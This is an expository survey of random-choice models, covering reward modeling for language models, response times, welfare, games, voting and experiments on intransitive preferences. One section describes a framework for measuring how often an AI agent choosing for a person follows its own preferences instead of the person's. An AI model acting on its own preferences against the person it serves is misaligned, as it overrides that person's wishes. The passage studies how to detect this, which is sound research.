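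Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, prove that a version of this works when there are infinitely many options, such as bundles of goods. The observer offers randomly drawn pairs of bundles and picks the utility function that explains the most choices. As the data grow, this function converges to the true one. The proof requires preferences that are not too complicated, and utilities that either don't change too abruptly or scale up in proportion to the bundle. For utilities that don't change too abruptly, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data with two goods and 64 times as much with three.

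Chambers and colleagues call their assumptions about errors mild, since the chance of a mistake can vary almost arbitrarily from pair to pair. They do require the probability of choosing the better bundle to exceed one half by some fixed margin, however similar the bundles are. The 90 percent user meets this requirement, but a Bradley-Terry user doesn't, because their choices approach a coin flip as the utility gap shrinks to zero.

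Researchers who train language models have reached a similar idea. They usually fit a Bradley-Terry *reward model*, which gives each response a score, to people's comparisons between responses. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that the scores only need to put responses in the right order, which they call *order consistency*. They assume that annotators are more likely to judge a pair correctly when the difference in true utility is larger. This is the unknown-link condition, which is stronger than order preservation but doesn't specify the curve relating utility differences to choice probabilities.

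They also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators' judgments will mostly agree with the true order, but the required agreement is very high. If a model agrees with 99.75 percent of the judgments, for instance, the share of pairs it orders correctly is guaranteed to be at least 75 percent minus the share on which annotators are less than 97.3 percent accurate. In one of the paper's examples, annotators are right only 67.5 percent of the time, so no model could agree with them anywhere near 99.75 percent of the time. The argument from expected agreement better supports their position, because it holds at any accuracy above one half.

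Sun and colleagues propose an alternative to Bradley-Terry that ignores the pairing. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. This amounts to counting wins, except that the classifier can also estimate the share of wins for a response that nobody has compared. The score therefore depends on the opponents, so a mediocre response that faced only terrible ones will score highly.

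*Sign-SZPO* (2025) improves an AI agent without using scores. It estimates only which of two versions of the agent's behavior people prefer, not by how much, so it doesn't require a known link function.

When options have measurable features, the observer may know the direction of each feature's effect but not its size. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study evaluators, such as hotel guests and reviewers of scientific papers, who rate several criteria and also give an overall score. They assume only that the overall score never falls when a criterion improves, which is a form of monotone regression. Their method concerns ratings instead of choices, but like order preservation, it assumes a direction without a formula.

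Suppose a reviewer thinks a paper is only as good as its weakest aspect. A paper with 4 for soundness and 1 for contribution deserves a 1, and a paper with 2 for both deserves a 2. A linear model with equal weights would rank the first paper higher. Kitch and Shah prove that for some monotone functions, even the best model that adds up a separate effect for each criterion ranks items as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor.

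Their own method fits a monotone function but penalizes departures from a straight line. It chooses the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. In theory, it can learn any monotone function and does nearly as well as linear regression when the true function is linear. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, its reducible error (the part a better model could remove) was up to 69 percent lower than that of linear regression. Predictions of individual ratings improved modestly, because most of the remaining error was noise.

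### What choices from three options add

Choices between two options can show which has higher utility, but may not show how much their utilities differ. In correlated probit, the probability of choosing one option over the other depends on the utility gap divided by the standard deviation of the noise difference, so an observer can't distinguish a small gap with little noise from a large gap with a lot of noise.

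Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, give the proof mentioned at the start that choices from pairs can never resolve this ambiguity. For any correlated probit model with at least three options, infinitely many others give the same probabilities for every pair. In the simplest case, three options A, B and C are equally good, and the user splits every pair 50–50 whatever the correlations. But when the user picks the best of all three, each option gets a third of the choices if the noise is independent with equal variances. If B and C instead have nearly identical noise, A gets close to half, and B and C get about a quarter each.

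Choices from sets of three are enough to determine all the utilities and correlations, apart from the unit of utility and any noise that all the options share. Estimating them within an error of ε for n options requires a number of observations roughly proportional to n²/ε², and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this. The number of observations in their guarantee also grows with the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is the probability of the least likely ranking of any three options. The guarantee therefore shows how the difficulty scales, but not how much data a real study would need.

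The menu of three adds this information only if the observer assumes normal noise. For a user who is merely reasonable, a menu of three reveals only a ranking, as pairs do, because the menu's choice probabilities needn't have any particular relation to those of the pairs. If the user's noise is unequal or correlated, order preservation can fail on the larger menu, as it did for the earlier user with unequal noise, who chose C more often than B. An observer who assumed correlated probit could still recover that user's utilities of 2, 1 and 0 by combining the pairs with the menu of three.

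### When a ranking is enough

The observer needs only a ranking to pick the best option for a user from a known list. For instance, a developer can have a language model write sixteen answers and show the user the one with the highest score. Any scores that put the answers in the right order would select the same one. A ranking is also enough to choose the best option within a fixed budget.

Knowing the order of the options' utilities is not enough to compare gambles, because whether B for certain is better than a coin flip between A and C depends on the sizes of the utility gaps between the three.

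However, the observer can include gambles among the options. Suppose the user is equally likely to choose B for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C. If the user is reasonable, the two are equally good. If the true utility of a gamble is also the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, B has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. The observer has learned a cardinal utility without a link function, but only by assuming something about how the user values risk.

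Chambers and colleagues prove that this approach also works in the limit for gambles over money. If the observer's estimates converge to the user's true preferences, the estimated utilities converge too, provided that the worst amount always has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. They give an example in which, without this fixed scale, the utilities become useless even though the preferences are right at every stage. In a simple version, A, B and C have estimated utilities of 10 + 2/k, 10 + 1/k and 10 after k rounds of data. The order is always correct, but all three utilities converge to 10, which would mean that the user doesn't care which option they get.

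Averaging utility across people also requires more than each person's ranking of the options. As the example of pooled users showed, the observer needs to know how much each person's utility differs between options and how to compare units of utility between people.

The third case is a trade-off between utility and a penalty. If the penalty for choosing A is 1.5 units of utility larger than the penalty for choosing B, the user should take B when the utilities are 2, 1 and 0, but A when they are 100, 1 and 0. The standard way of training language models makes this kind of trade-off, because it rewards high scores but penalizes the model for departing from its original behavior. Suppose three responses are equally likely before training and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With the usual penalty at a weight of 1, the trained model gives them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. Cubing the rewards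 keeps their order, but the trained model then gives the first response 99.9 percent of the time.

Order consistency is therefore enough for selecting among finished answers, one of the uses Sun and colleagues have in mind, but not for this kind of training. An unknown link comes closer to being enough, because it leaves only the scale and a shift for each prompt undetermined. The shift doesn't affect which response is better, and doubling the scale has the same effect as halving the weight of the penalty, which the developer has to choose anyway.

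### Skewed noise and response times

Everything so far has assumed that the option the user picks more often is the better one. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, object that choices alone can't establish this. Noise that averages zero can still make a user pick the worse option most of the time if it is skewed enough. Without restrictions on the noise, we therefore can't infer from choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 which option has the higher utility. The objection applies when the options have different kinds of noise. If the two noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, any skew cancels out in their difference.

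In their example, a user chooses between 1 dollar for certain and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of 20 dollars. The user values z dollars at z^α, where α varies from day to day, evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. When α is below 1, which happens on 60 percent of days, the user is cautious and takes the dollar. But on the other days the user often strongly prefers the ticket, so its average utility is about 0.05 higher than the dollar's. An observer who goes by the majority of choices would conclude that the dollar is better.

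The example depends on how we compare utilities across days. It sets the utility of 1 dollar to 1 every day. If we instead set the utility of 20 dollars to 1 every day, the choices stay the same, but the dollar has an average utility of 0.096 and the ticket only 0.05. This makes it less clear that the majority is wrong. The problem resembles that of averaging utilities across different people, except that here we average across one person's moods.

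Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times to detect skew. Since people tend to decide faster when one option seems much better, a fast choice of B suggests that B seemed far better at that moment, and a slow one that it was a close call. Write p(A) and p(B) for the probabilities of the two choices, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) for the shares of A choices and B choices that the user makes within time t. Then A is at least as good as B if

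p(A) · F_A(t) ≥ p(B) · F_B(t) for every time t.

In words, whatever deadline the observer sets, the user has chosen A at least as often as B by then. The proof has three steps:

1. A choice within time t means that the difference in momentary utility was at least some size v. The observer doesn't need to know v, as long as it is the same for both options.
2. The condition therefore says that, for every v, A seems better by at least v at least as often as B does.
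3. Large differences in favor of B can't then outweigh those in favor of A, so the average difference is zero or positive.

In the lottery example, the dollar never seems better by more than 0.83, while the ticket can seem better by as much as 2.31. The fastest 20 percent of choices are all for the ticket, so the condition doesn't hold for the dollar. It doesn't hold for the ticket either, because the user chooses the dollar more often overall. The observer therefore draws no conclusion.

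Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the noise is symmetric, this more cautious condition always identifies the better option, as a simple majority would. In real data, it often can't determine which option is better. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, report that slightly more than 60 percent of the inconsistent choices in one earlier experiment reveal a preference under this condition.

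With symmetric noise, response times can rank two options that the user has never compared. Suppose the user picks A over D 80 percent of the time, and A is better by m. The user picks D when the momentary difference falls below zero, which happens 20 percent of the time. By symmetry, the difference also exceeds 2m 20 percent of the time. These cases are the fastest quarter of the A choices, since 20 is a quarter of 80, so the cutoff time between them and the other A choices corresponds to a difference of 2m. The observer can do the same for B and D, using the fastest ninth of the B choices if the user picks B 90 percent of the time. The option with the shorter cutoff time is better. In the four-option example, response times could therefore have ranked A and B if the user had compared each of them with D.

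All of this assumes that speed depends on utility in the same way for both options. Benkert and colleagues call this the most natural assumption, and show that the test requires only one other fact about the relationship, that larger differences in utility lead to faster choices. But the assumption can fail for the same reason that choices mislead. A user may choose a familiar option both often and quickly out of habit, and the test would count the habit as a preference.

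## What follows for welfare, games and voting

A reasonable user still makes mistakes, which affect the utility the user gets from a menu, how opponents fare in a game and who wins an election. Some conclusions about these outcomes require only that choice probabilities rise with true utility, while others depend on the exact probabilities.

### Better than choosing at random

Suppose the noise in a user's choices is error, so the user gets the true utility of whatever they choose. From a menu S of n options, the user's expected utility is

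W = the sum of p(i | S)·u(i) over all options i in S.

For a reasonable user, W is never below the average utility of the options, which is what someone choosing at random would expect. The proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality:

1. Take any two options i and j. The better one has the higher probability, so (p(i | S) − p(j | S))·(u(i) − u(j)) ≥ 0.
2. Adding this up over all n² ordered pairs gives 2n·W − 2·(the sum of the probabilities)·(the sum of the utilities) ≥ 0.
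3. The probabilities sum to 1, so W is at least the sum of the utilities divided by n.

If any two options differ in utility, the inequality is strict. In the running example, the user who picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an expected utility of 1.5, compared with 1 for random choice. The weak version of order preservation is enough for steps 1 to 3, though the coin-flipper only matches the average.

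A reasonable user picks one of the k best of n options with probability at least k/n, so they still beat random choice under any increasing rescaling of utility. With utilities 100, 1 and 0, the same user expects 60.3, compared with 33.7 from random choice.

Users who violate order preservation can do worse than if they chose at random. The diner who chose between an old favorite worth 0.2 and three new restaurants worth 0 picked the favorite 19.4 percent of the time. That gives an expected utility of 0.039, whereas picking a restaurant at random would give 0.05. Not every violation does this much harm. The default-weighted user, who favors B over A, still has an expected utility of 1.21.

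Order preservation alone can't narrow W down any further. With utilities 2, 1 and 0, a reasonable user's expected utility can be anywhere between 1 and 2.

### When more or better options hurt

A plain logit user who chooses between options worth 2 and 0 picks the better one 88.1 percent of the time and gets 1.76 on average. The table shows what happens when the menu gains another option worth 0, or when the worse option improves to 0.5. The last column counts the noise as part of what the user gets, which is correct if the noise is a passing taste that the observer can't see.

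| Menu | Expected utility if noise is error | Expected utility if noise is real value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| 2, 0 and 0 | 1.57 | 2.24 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 1.73 | 2.20 |

If the noise in the user's choices is error, both changes hurt the user. Under Luce's rule, a new option doesn't change the odds of choosing one old option over another. The new W is therefore a weighted average of the old W and the new option's utility, and it falls whenever the new option is worth less than the old W. Even an option worth 1.7 would hurt this user slightly.

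Improving the worse option gives the user more when they pick it by mistake, but it also makes them pick it more often. For a plain logit user, the added mistakes outweigh the gain as long as the option is more than one unit below W. In the example, W falls until the worse option is worth 0.72, and it doesn't return to its original 1.76 until the option is worth about 1.26.

If the noise is real value to the user, adding or improving an option can't make the user worse off. The user always chooses the option with the highest sum of utility and noise, and neither change can lower that maximum. This holds in every random utility model, whatever the noise distribution.

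Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, study these effects for people who choose between AI models with different strengths. They treat noise as error, so picking a worse model for a task counts as a mistake. In one of their examples, one model is worth 8 on the first task and 5 on the second, and another is worth 5 and 8. A third model, worth 6 and 8.1, has a higher total than either, but adding it lowers the total value that a logit user gets from the two tasks, because the user sometimes picks it instead of the best model on the first task.

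This example uses the logit formula, but Donahue and Raghavan prove that improvements can hurt under every version of Luce's rule in which strength rises smoothly with utility. In the proof, they hold a bad option fixed and make its rival better and better. Improving the bad option then draws some choices away from the rival, and the loss from each grows without limit.

The result does not extend to all reasonable users. Donahue and Raghavan construct a rule that amounts to drawing two options from the menu at random and choosing between them. If the gap between the two is x, the user picks the better one with probability (x + c) / (x + 2c), where c is a positive constant. This user is reasonable, and improvements never hurt them. With c = 1 and utilities of 2 and 0, their expected utility is 1.5, which rises to 1.57 when the worse option improves to 0.5. The rule differs from logit in how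 quickly mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. With two options, the expected loss is the gap times the probability of a mistake. This product never shrinks as the gap grows under the pairwise rule, but under logit it shrinks once the gap is large, so a terrible alternative lowers expected utility less than a mediocre one.

However, adding another option worth 0 lowers this user's expected utility from 1.5 to 1. Donahue and Raghavan prove that if a choice rule is continuous and label-free, and no option becomes more likely when a rival improves, then the rule can't guarantee both that improving an option never lowers expected utility and that adding one never does. For a reasonable user, part of the reason is that if A is the only option, adding a worse option B lowers W unless the user never picks B. But a continuous, label-free user picks B nearly half the time when it is almost as good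 as A.

With larger menus, order preservation alone doesn't determine how adding an option affects a user's expected utility. A reasonable user who faces options worth 2 and 0 has an expected utility between 1 and 2. Adding another option worth 0 widens that range to between 0.67 and 2. The user's expected utility might even rise if they choose more carefully from the longer menu.

### What producers build for noisy users

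Donahue and Raghavan also ask which models developers would build for such users. Public leaderboards often rank AI models by *win rate*, the probability that users pick them. Suppose an existing model is worth 5 on each of two tasks, and a developer can divide 12 units of value between the tasks. Splitting them evenly gives the new model a win rate of 73 percent on both tasks. Putting everything into one task gives it nearly 100 percent there and about 1 percent on the other, an average of about 50 percent. A developer who wants a high win rate will prefer the even split, but the user gets more total value from the two tasks when the new model specializes (17.0 compared with 11.5).

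Multiplying each win by the value of the winning answer would reverse the developer's incentive, because the specialist would then score 12.0 and the generalist 8.8. The general theorems about these incentives assume the logit formula, because they depend on how quickly extra value stops attracting more users. Weighting wins by value also requires users to report how good an answer is, which is harder than saying which answer they prefer.

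### Predicting play in games

In a game, the payoff from an action depends on what the other players do, so one player's mistakes change what is best for the others. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, each player's responses satisfy the four axioms described earlier. Calculating such an equilibrium requires a formula like logit. Order preservation alone narrows the prediction to a set of possible outcomes, not a single one.

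Goeree and Louis (2018) illustrate this in *M Equilibrium* with a version of the game of chicken. Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| Row plays B | 1, 10 | 2, 2 |

Let q be the probability that Row plays A, and r the probability that Column does.

1. Row expects 6(1 − r) from A and 2 − r from B, so A is better for Row when r is below 4/5.
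2. Column expects 10(1 − q) from A and 2 − q from B, so A is better for Column when q is below 8/9.
3. If both players preserve order, Row plays A more than half the time when r is below 4/5, and less than half when r is above it. Column does the same around q = 8/9.

Apart from ties, this leaves three regions:

| Better action | Row plays A (%) | Column plays A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A for both | 50 to 89 | 50 to 80 |
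| A for Row, B for Column | above 89 | below 50 |
| B for Row, A for Column | below 50 | above 80 |

B can't be better for both, because Column would then have to play A more than 80 percent of the time and also less than half the time. The three regions cover 27 percent of all combinations of q and r, so the other 73 percent would contradict order preservation.

The logit formula narrows the prediction to a single point for each value of its rationality parameter. With a parameter of 0.1, the equilibrium has Row playing A 53 percent of the time and Column 58 percent, which is in the first region. With a parameter of 1, Row's figure is 27 percent and Column's is 99.6 percent, which is in the third region. An analyst who doesn't know the parameter can therefore get very different predictions from the same formula.

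Rank-dependent choice equilibrium also predicts the three regions, since Goeree and colleagues built that theory on order preservation alone. *M equilibrium* adds a theory of beliefs. A player's beliefs about the others may be wrong, as long as they imply the same ranking of the player's own actions as correct beliefs would. For example, if Column plays A 60 percent of the time, Row may believe the figure is 10 percent, because A is better for Row in either case. Comparing the two actions gives Row no reason to revise this belief.

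These sets shrink quickly in larger games. A player with three actions can rank them in six ways, and each ranking covers a sixth of the player's possible choice probabilities. With three such players, one combination of rankings covers 1/216 of their possible choice probabilities. Goeree and Louis show that even if such a game has several M equilibria, together they cover less than a sixth. This partly answers the objection by Haile and colleagues that a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behavior, because it can do so only if the noise is allowed to make worse actions more likely than better ones.

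Order preservation restricts behavior less when payoffs change. If Row's payoff of 6 rises to 11, A is better for Row whenever r is below 9/10. Suppose Column keeps playing A 60 percent of the time. A responsive Row must then play A more often than before, but a Row who only preserves order could reduce how often they play A from 80 percent to 55 percent.

### Why separate games lead back to logit

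Many rules preserve order, but surprisingly few further conditions are needed to single out logit. Sandomirskiy and colleagues combine their weak monotonicity condition with *bracketing*, which concerns people who play two unrelated games at once and receive the sum of the payoffs. A theory satisfies bracketing if it allows the prediction that they play each game independently, as they would on its own. If a theory satisfies both conditions and treats all players alike, it either predicts only Nash equilibria or predicts only logit equilibria with one fixed rationality parameter.

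The formula can be derived from three choices a player might face: x or nothing, y or nothing, and x + y or nothing. Taking the money in the first two choices but not the third pays x + y in total, and so does taking it only in the third. If outcomes with equal totals are equally probable, and the player makes the three choices independently, the odds of taking x + y must equal the odds of taking x times the odds of taking y. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises in proportion to the payoff, which is the logit rule.

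A Thurstone-Mosteller player is reasonable in each choice but not in all three together. Suppose the three choices offer payoffs of 1, 1 and 2, each against nothing, and the noise has variance 1 for each option. The player takes 1 over nothing 76.0 percent of the time and 2 over nothing 92.1 percent. Taking both 1s and declining the 2 has a probability of 4.5 percent, while taking only the 2 has a probability of 5.3 percent, although both combinations pay 2. If the third payoff were very slightly below 2, taking only that payoff would be worse than taking both 1s but still more likely.

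That counts in favor of logit only if we expect order preservation to hold for combinations of unrelated choices. The result is about consistency and gives no evidence of how people behave. The estimates in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* strongly rejected the logit formula in a matching pennies experiment.

### Voters who make mistakes

In an election, order preservation for each voter puts no limit on how bad the winner can be. Suppose voters and candidates have positions in space, and a winner is worse the greater the average distance from the voters. Candidates A and B are 1 apart. Ninety percent of voters are at B's position but choose carelessly, voting for B only 50.1 percent of the time. The other 10 percent are almost halfway between the two, slightly closer to A, and vote for A 99 percent of the time. Every voter is reasonable, yet A wins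 with about 55 percent of the vote, and the average distance to A is about 19 times the average distance to B. We can raise this ratio without limit by making the second group smaller and the first group's votes closer to even.

A limit requires a common rule that connects how often voters make mistakes to how much is at stake. Goyal and Sarmasarkar set out three axioms for such a rule. All three concern the probability that a voter ranks one candidate above another:

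- **Scale-freeness:** multiplying all distances by the same number changes nothing.
- **Independence of other candidates:** the probability doesn't depend on how far away any third candidate is.
- **Strict monotonicity:** if one candidate moves away while the other stays put, the voter becomes more likely to rank the other one higher.

Strict monotonicity is responsiveness applied to pairs. The rules in the paper also treat candidates alike, so a voter is equally likely to rank two equally distant candidates in either order. Together, these conditions imply that the voter ranks the closer of two candidates higher more than half the time.

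| Model | Scale-freeness | Independence of other candidates | Strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows | yes | no | no |
| Plackett-Luce, strength falls exponentially with distance | no | yes | yes |
| Plackett-Luce, strength is a negative power of distance | yes | yes | yes |

In the Mallows model with a flip probability of one quarter, a voter ranks A above B 75 percent of the time if they are neighbors in the true ranking. If C moves between them, this probability rises to 87 percent, which violates independence. Changing the true utility of A or B without changing the true ranking has no effect, which violates strict monotonicity.

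The two Plackett-Luce models differ in whether choice probabilities depend on the ratio of the candidates' distances or on the difference between them. If a candidate's strength is 1 divided by the square of the distance, a voter ranks a candidate at distance 1 above one at distance 2 with probability 80 percent, and the same holds for distances of 10 and 20. With exponential strengths, the probability is 73 percent for distances of 1 and 2 and more than 99.99 percent for 10 and 20. Both models favor the closer candidate, so order preservation is no basis for choosing between them. Scale-freeness is convenient if distance has no natural unit, but it also implies that voters can tell two remote candidates apart as easily as two nearby ones when the ratio of the distances is the same.

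Goyal and Sarmasarkar then calculate each voting rule's *metric distortion*, the worst-case ratio of voters' total distance from the winner to their total distance from the best candidate. When voters make no mistakes, picking a random voter's favorite has a distortion of 3, better than Copeland's 5. Mistakes reverse this order. With the inverse-square rule and many voters, Copeland's distortion is at most 2, while the random-voter rule's distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates. A voter is unlikely to mistakenly rank any particular distant candidate first, but with many such candidates the small probabilities add up. Copeland avoids this problem because it compares two candidates at a time across all voters, so most individual mistakes cancel out.

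The results for Copeland, plurality and random voters hold for any rule that satisfies the three axioms and some technical conditions on the shape of the curve. The results for Borda need the Plackett-Luce formula with powers of distance. Borda's distortion stays bounded if the power is at most 2. If the power is higher, which means voters make fewer mistakes, the distortion grows with the number of candidates.

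### Offering several AI responses

An AI model can also serve people with different preferences by offering each of them several responses to choose from. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, by Yang Cai and Weiqiang Zheng, shows that a developer whose model offers k responses can guarantee that users prefer one of them to a single response from any rival model at least k/(k + 1) of the time. That is 50 percent with one response, 75 percent with three, and 90 percent with nine.

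The k responses are independent draws from one model, trained as if it were playing a game:

1. Each of k + 1 players submits one response, and a random user picks a favorite. Every player wants to be picked.
2. In a symmetric equilibrium, all players draw their responses from the same distribution, so each wins with probability 1/(k + 1).
3. No player can do better by switching to another distribution. A rival who faces k draws from the equilibrium distribution therefore wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and the k draws win the rest.

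No method can improve on this guarantee in general, because if a Plackett-Luce user finds all responses equally good, any k responses beat any single response with probability exactly k/(k + 1).

The guarantee covers populations in which each user has a fixed ranking or follows their own Plackett-Luce model. Cai and Zheng also define a broader class of random utility preferences that includes both. For this class, they prove a guarantee of k/(k + m) against a rival who offers m independent draws from a single distribution. Users don't have to agree with each other or share a link function. But the random utility assumption matters, because it makes picking a favorite from the k responses and then comparing it with the rival's equivalent to picking from all k + 1 at once. For a user who is merely reasonable, the two procedures can give different results.

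Standard training can waste the extra responses. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model to win at least half the time against any other model. If 51 percent of users prefer response X and 49 percent prefer Y, the trained model always gives X. Showing X three times is no better than showing it once, and the 49 percent who prefer Y would still choose a rival model that offers it.

A model can raise its win rate while lowering the user's expected utility. Suppose a plain logit user chooses between two models' responses, each worth 2. Each model wins half the time. If one model adds a second response worth 0, its win rate rises to 53 percent, but the user's expected utility falls from 2 to 1.87, provided the noise in the user's choices is error.

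### Telling an AI agent's preferences from its user's

When an AI agent chooses on a person's behalf, its choices may reflect the person's preferences, its own, or both. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) proposes a way to separate them. In the *Luce Alignment Model*, the agent follows the person's Luce choice rule with probability α (its *compliance*) and otherwise follows its own Luce choice rule.

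The method relies on the fact that a mixture of two different Luce rules, like a pool of different logit users, violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Write a for the agent's choice probabilities and h for the person's, and let S be the full menu and T the menu {A, B}. Then α = Δ/Φ, where

Δ = a(A | S)·a(B | T) − a(B | S)·a(A | T), and

Φ = a(A | S)·h(B | T) + h(A | S)·a(B | T) − a(B | S)·h(A | T) − h(B | S)·a(A | T).

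Δ measures the violation in the agent's own choices, and Φ compares the agent's choices on one menu with the person's on the other. In Suleymanov's example, the person's strengths for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and the agent's are 1, 2 and 3. The agent complies half the time, so it picks each option 1/3 of the time from the full menu. From {A, B}, it picks A 7/15 of the time, while the person picks A 3/5 of the time. Δ is therefore 1/45 and Φ is 2/45, and dividing Δ by Φ recovers the compliance of one half. Subtracting the person's part from the agent's choices then reveals the agent's own strengths.

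If the person is merely reasonable, the calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose the example changes only in how often the person picks A over B when C is absent. The agent still complies exactly half the time.

| Person picks A over B (%) | Estimated compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 50 |
| 62 | 68 |
| 65 | −57 |
| 80 | 26 |

All four people are reasonable, but only the first follows Luce's rule. The others violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives themselves, so part of the agent's violation comes from copying them, but the formula attributes all of it to mixing two rules. Φ is also close to zero here, so a deviation of a few percentage points can produce an impossible answer.

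An analyst who observes the person's choices can at least check whether they follow Luce's rule. Suleymanov also points out that a laboratory test could use an artificial person whose choices follow the rule by construction. The method would then be valid for the test, although the agent might treat a real person differently.

The problem is harder to notice when the analyst sees only the agent's choices. With at least four options, the analyst can usually still use the model to recover the two sets of strengths, but can't tell which belongs to the person and which to the agent. If the agent faithfully copies a reasonable person whose noise is normally distributed, its choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives because the person's do. An analyst who trusts the model would then conclude that the agent's preferences differ from the person's and that the agent sometimes acts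 on them.

Order preservation supports a more modest inference when the analyst can see both the person's and the agent's choices. If the person picks A more often than B from some menu but the agent picks B more often than A, the agent's own rule must favor B, however often it complies. If that rule is also reasonable, the agent prefers B to A. In the original example, the choices from {A, B} show that the agent prefers B to A. Equal shares are also informative if the agent complies at least some of the time. From the full menu, the agent picks B and C equally often while the person favors B, so the agent's own rule must favor C. The agent therefore ranks the options C, B, A, the reverse of the person's ranking. The choices from {B, C} alone would not have shown that the agent prefers C to B, because both the person and the agent pick B more often from that menu.

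## Do people choose this way? The experimental evidence

Nobody observes true utility, so ordinary choice data can only show whether some fixed set of utilities would make a user reasonable. The simplest failure is when a user picks A more often than B from one menu and B more often than A from another, because A would have to be both better and worse than B. When all the menus are pairs, each comparison appears in only one menu, so any failure must be a cycle (apart from exact ties).

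An experimenter who knows which option is better can also test whether the user chooses it more often. Experimenters come close to knowing this when people judge sizes, choose between a gamble and an improved copy of it, or play games with known payoffs.

These tests depend on whether a choice probability is above or below 50 percent, which is hard to establish when the two options are close. If a user has a 60 percent chance of picking A over B each time, there is still about a one in eight chance that they pick A fewer than 10 times in 20 choices.

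### Cycles among gambles

The best-known evidence of cycles comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). His main experiment used five gambles, each offering a chance of a cash prize. The table shows the versions from a replication in *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), with prizes in 2007 dollars.

| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
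| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |

Neighboring gambles differ by about 4 percentage points in the chance of winning. Someone who ignores such a small difference will take the larger prize, picking a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But a and e differ by 17 points. If that is too large to ignore, the same person will pick e over a, which completes a cycle.

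Eight students chose 20 times from each of the 10 pairs, with other questions in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Tversky concluded that some of them had cyclic preferences. But he had selected these eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles in a preliminary session, so the experiment could not show how common cycles are.

Sampling error can also produce cycles. Someone who finds all five gambles equally good and chooses at random is reasonable. Yet if this person makes 21 choices from each pair, their majority choices will contain a cycle 88 percent of the time.

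In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed Tversky's data with a test designed for this problem and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare several models of the same data and found that Tversky's account performed best. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out the kind of model they favor, in which a person's ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's conclusion was controversial partly because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order.

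New data have mostly weakened the case for cycles. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* describes a review of six replications. The early ones supported Tversky, but the more recent ones cast doubt on his evidence. *Risky decision making* also reports that recent attempts did not reproduce his pattern. A test with 20 choices per pair can easily miss a mild cycle, so these results do not prove that everyone's choices are weakly transitive. But clear cycles were rare even with gambles designed to produce them.

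### When tastes change between choices

Even a real cycle in someone's choices does not show that their preferences are cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of Jim, a student who meets his advisor three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two-thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the closer place, so her preferences on any given day are transitive.

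This is a *mixture model*. On each occasion the user has one definite ranking and follows it without error, but the ranking can change between occasions. The model does not imply weak stochastic transitivity, as the advisor's choices show, but it does restrict choice probabilities in another way. Suppose another advisor picks A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time. He ranks B above A on 10 percent of occasions and C above B on 10 percent. On the remaining occasions, which make up at least 80 percent of the total, he ranks A above B and B above C, so he must pick A over C. No mixture of rankings can therefore fit his choices if he picks A over C only 70 percent of the time.

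| | A over B (%) | B over C (%) | A over C (%) | Reasonable with fixed utilities | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's advisor | 67 | 67 | 33 | impossible | possible |
| The other advisor | 90 | 90 | 70 | possible | impossible |

The two models therefore make different predictions, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the mixture model. In Tversky's data, six of the eight students made choices outside the model's limits, but only one student's violation was statistically significant. They also ran their own experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected for cycles. Each student made 818 choices, one of which the experimenters played for real money or prizes. The choices covered the five gambles above, five with equal average payoffs, and five with prizes such as movie rentals and paperback books. Of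 the 54 resulting sets of choices, two significantly violated the model, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce about that many at the 5 percent level.

The test could have detected many violations of the model. When Regenwetter and colleagues simulated choices from 1,000 randomly drawn sets of probabilities that violate the model, the test rejected the model 77 percent of the time. They conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

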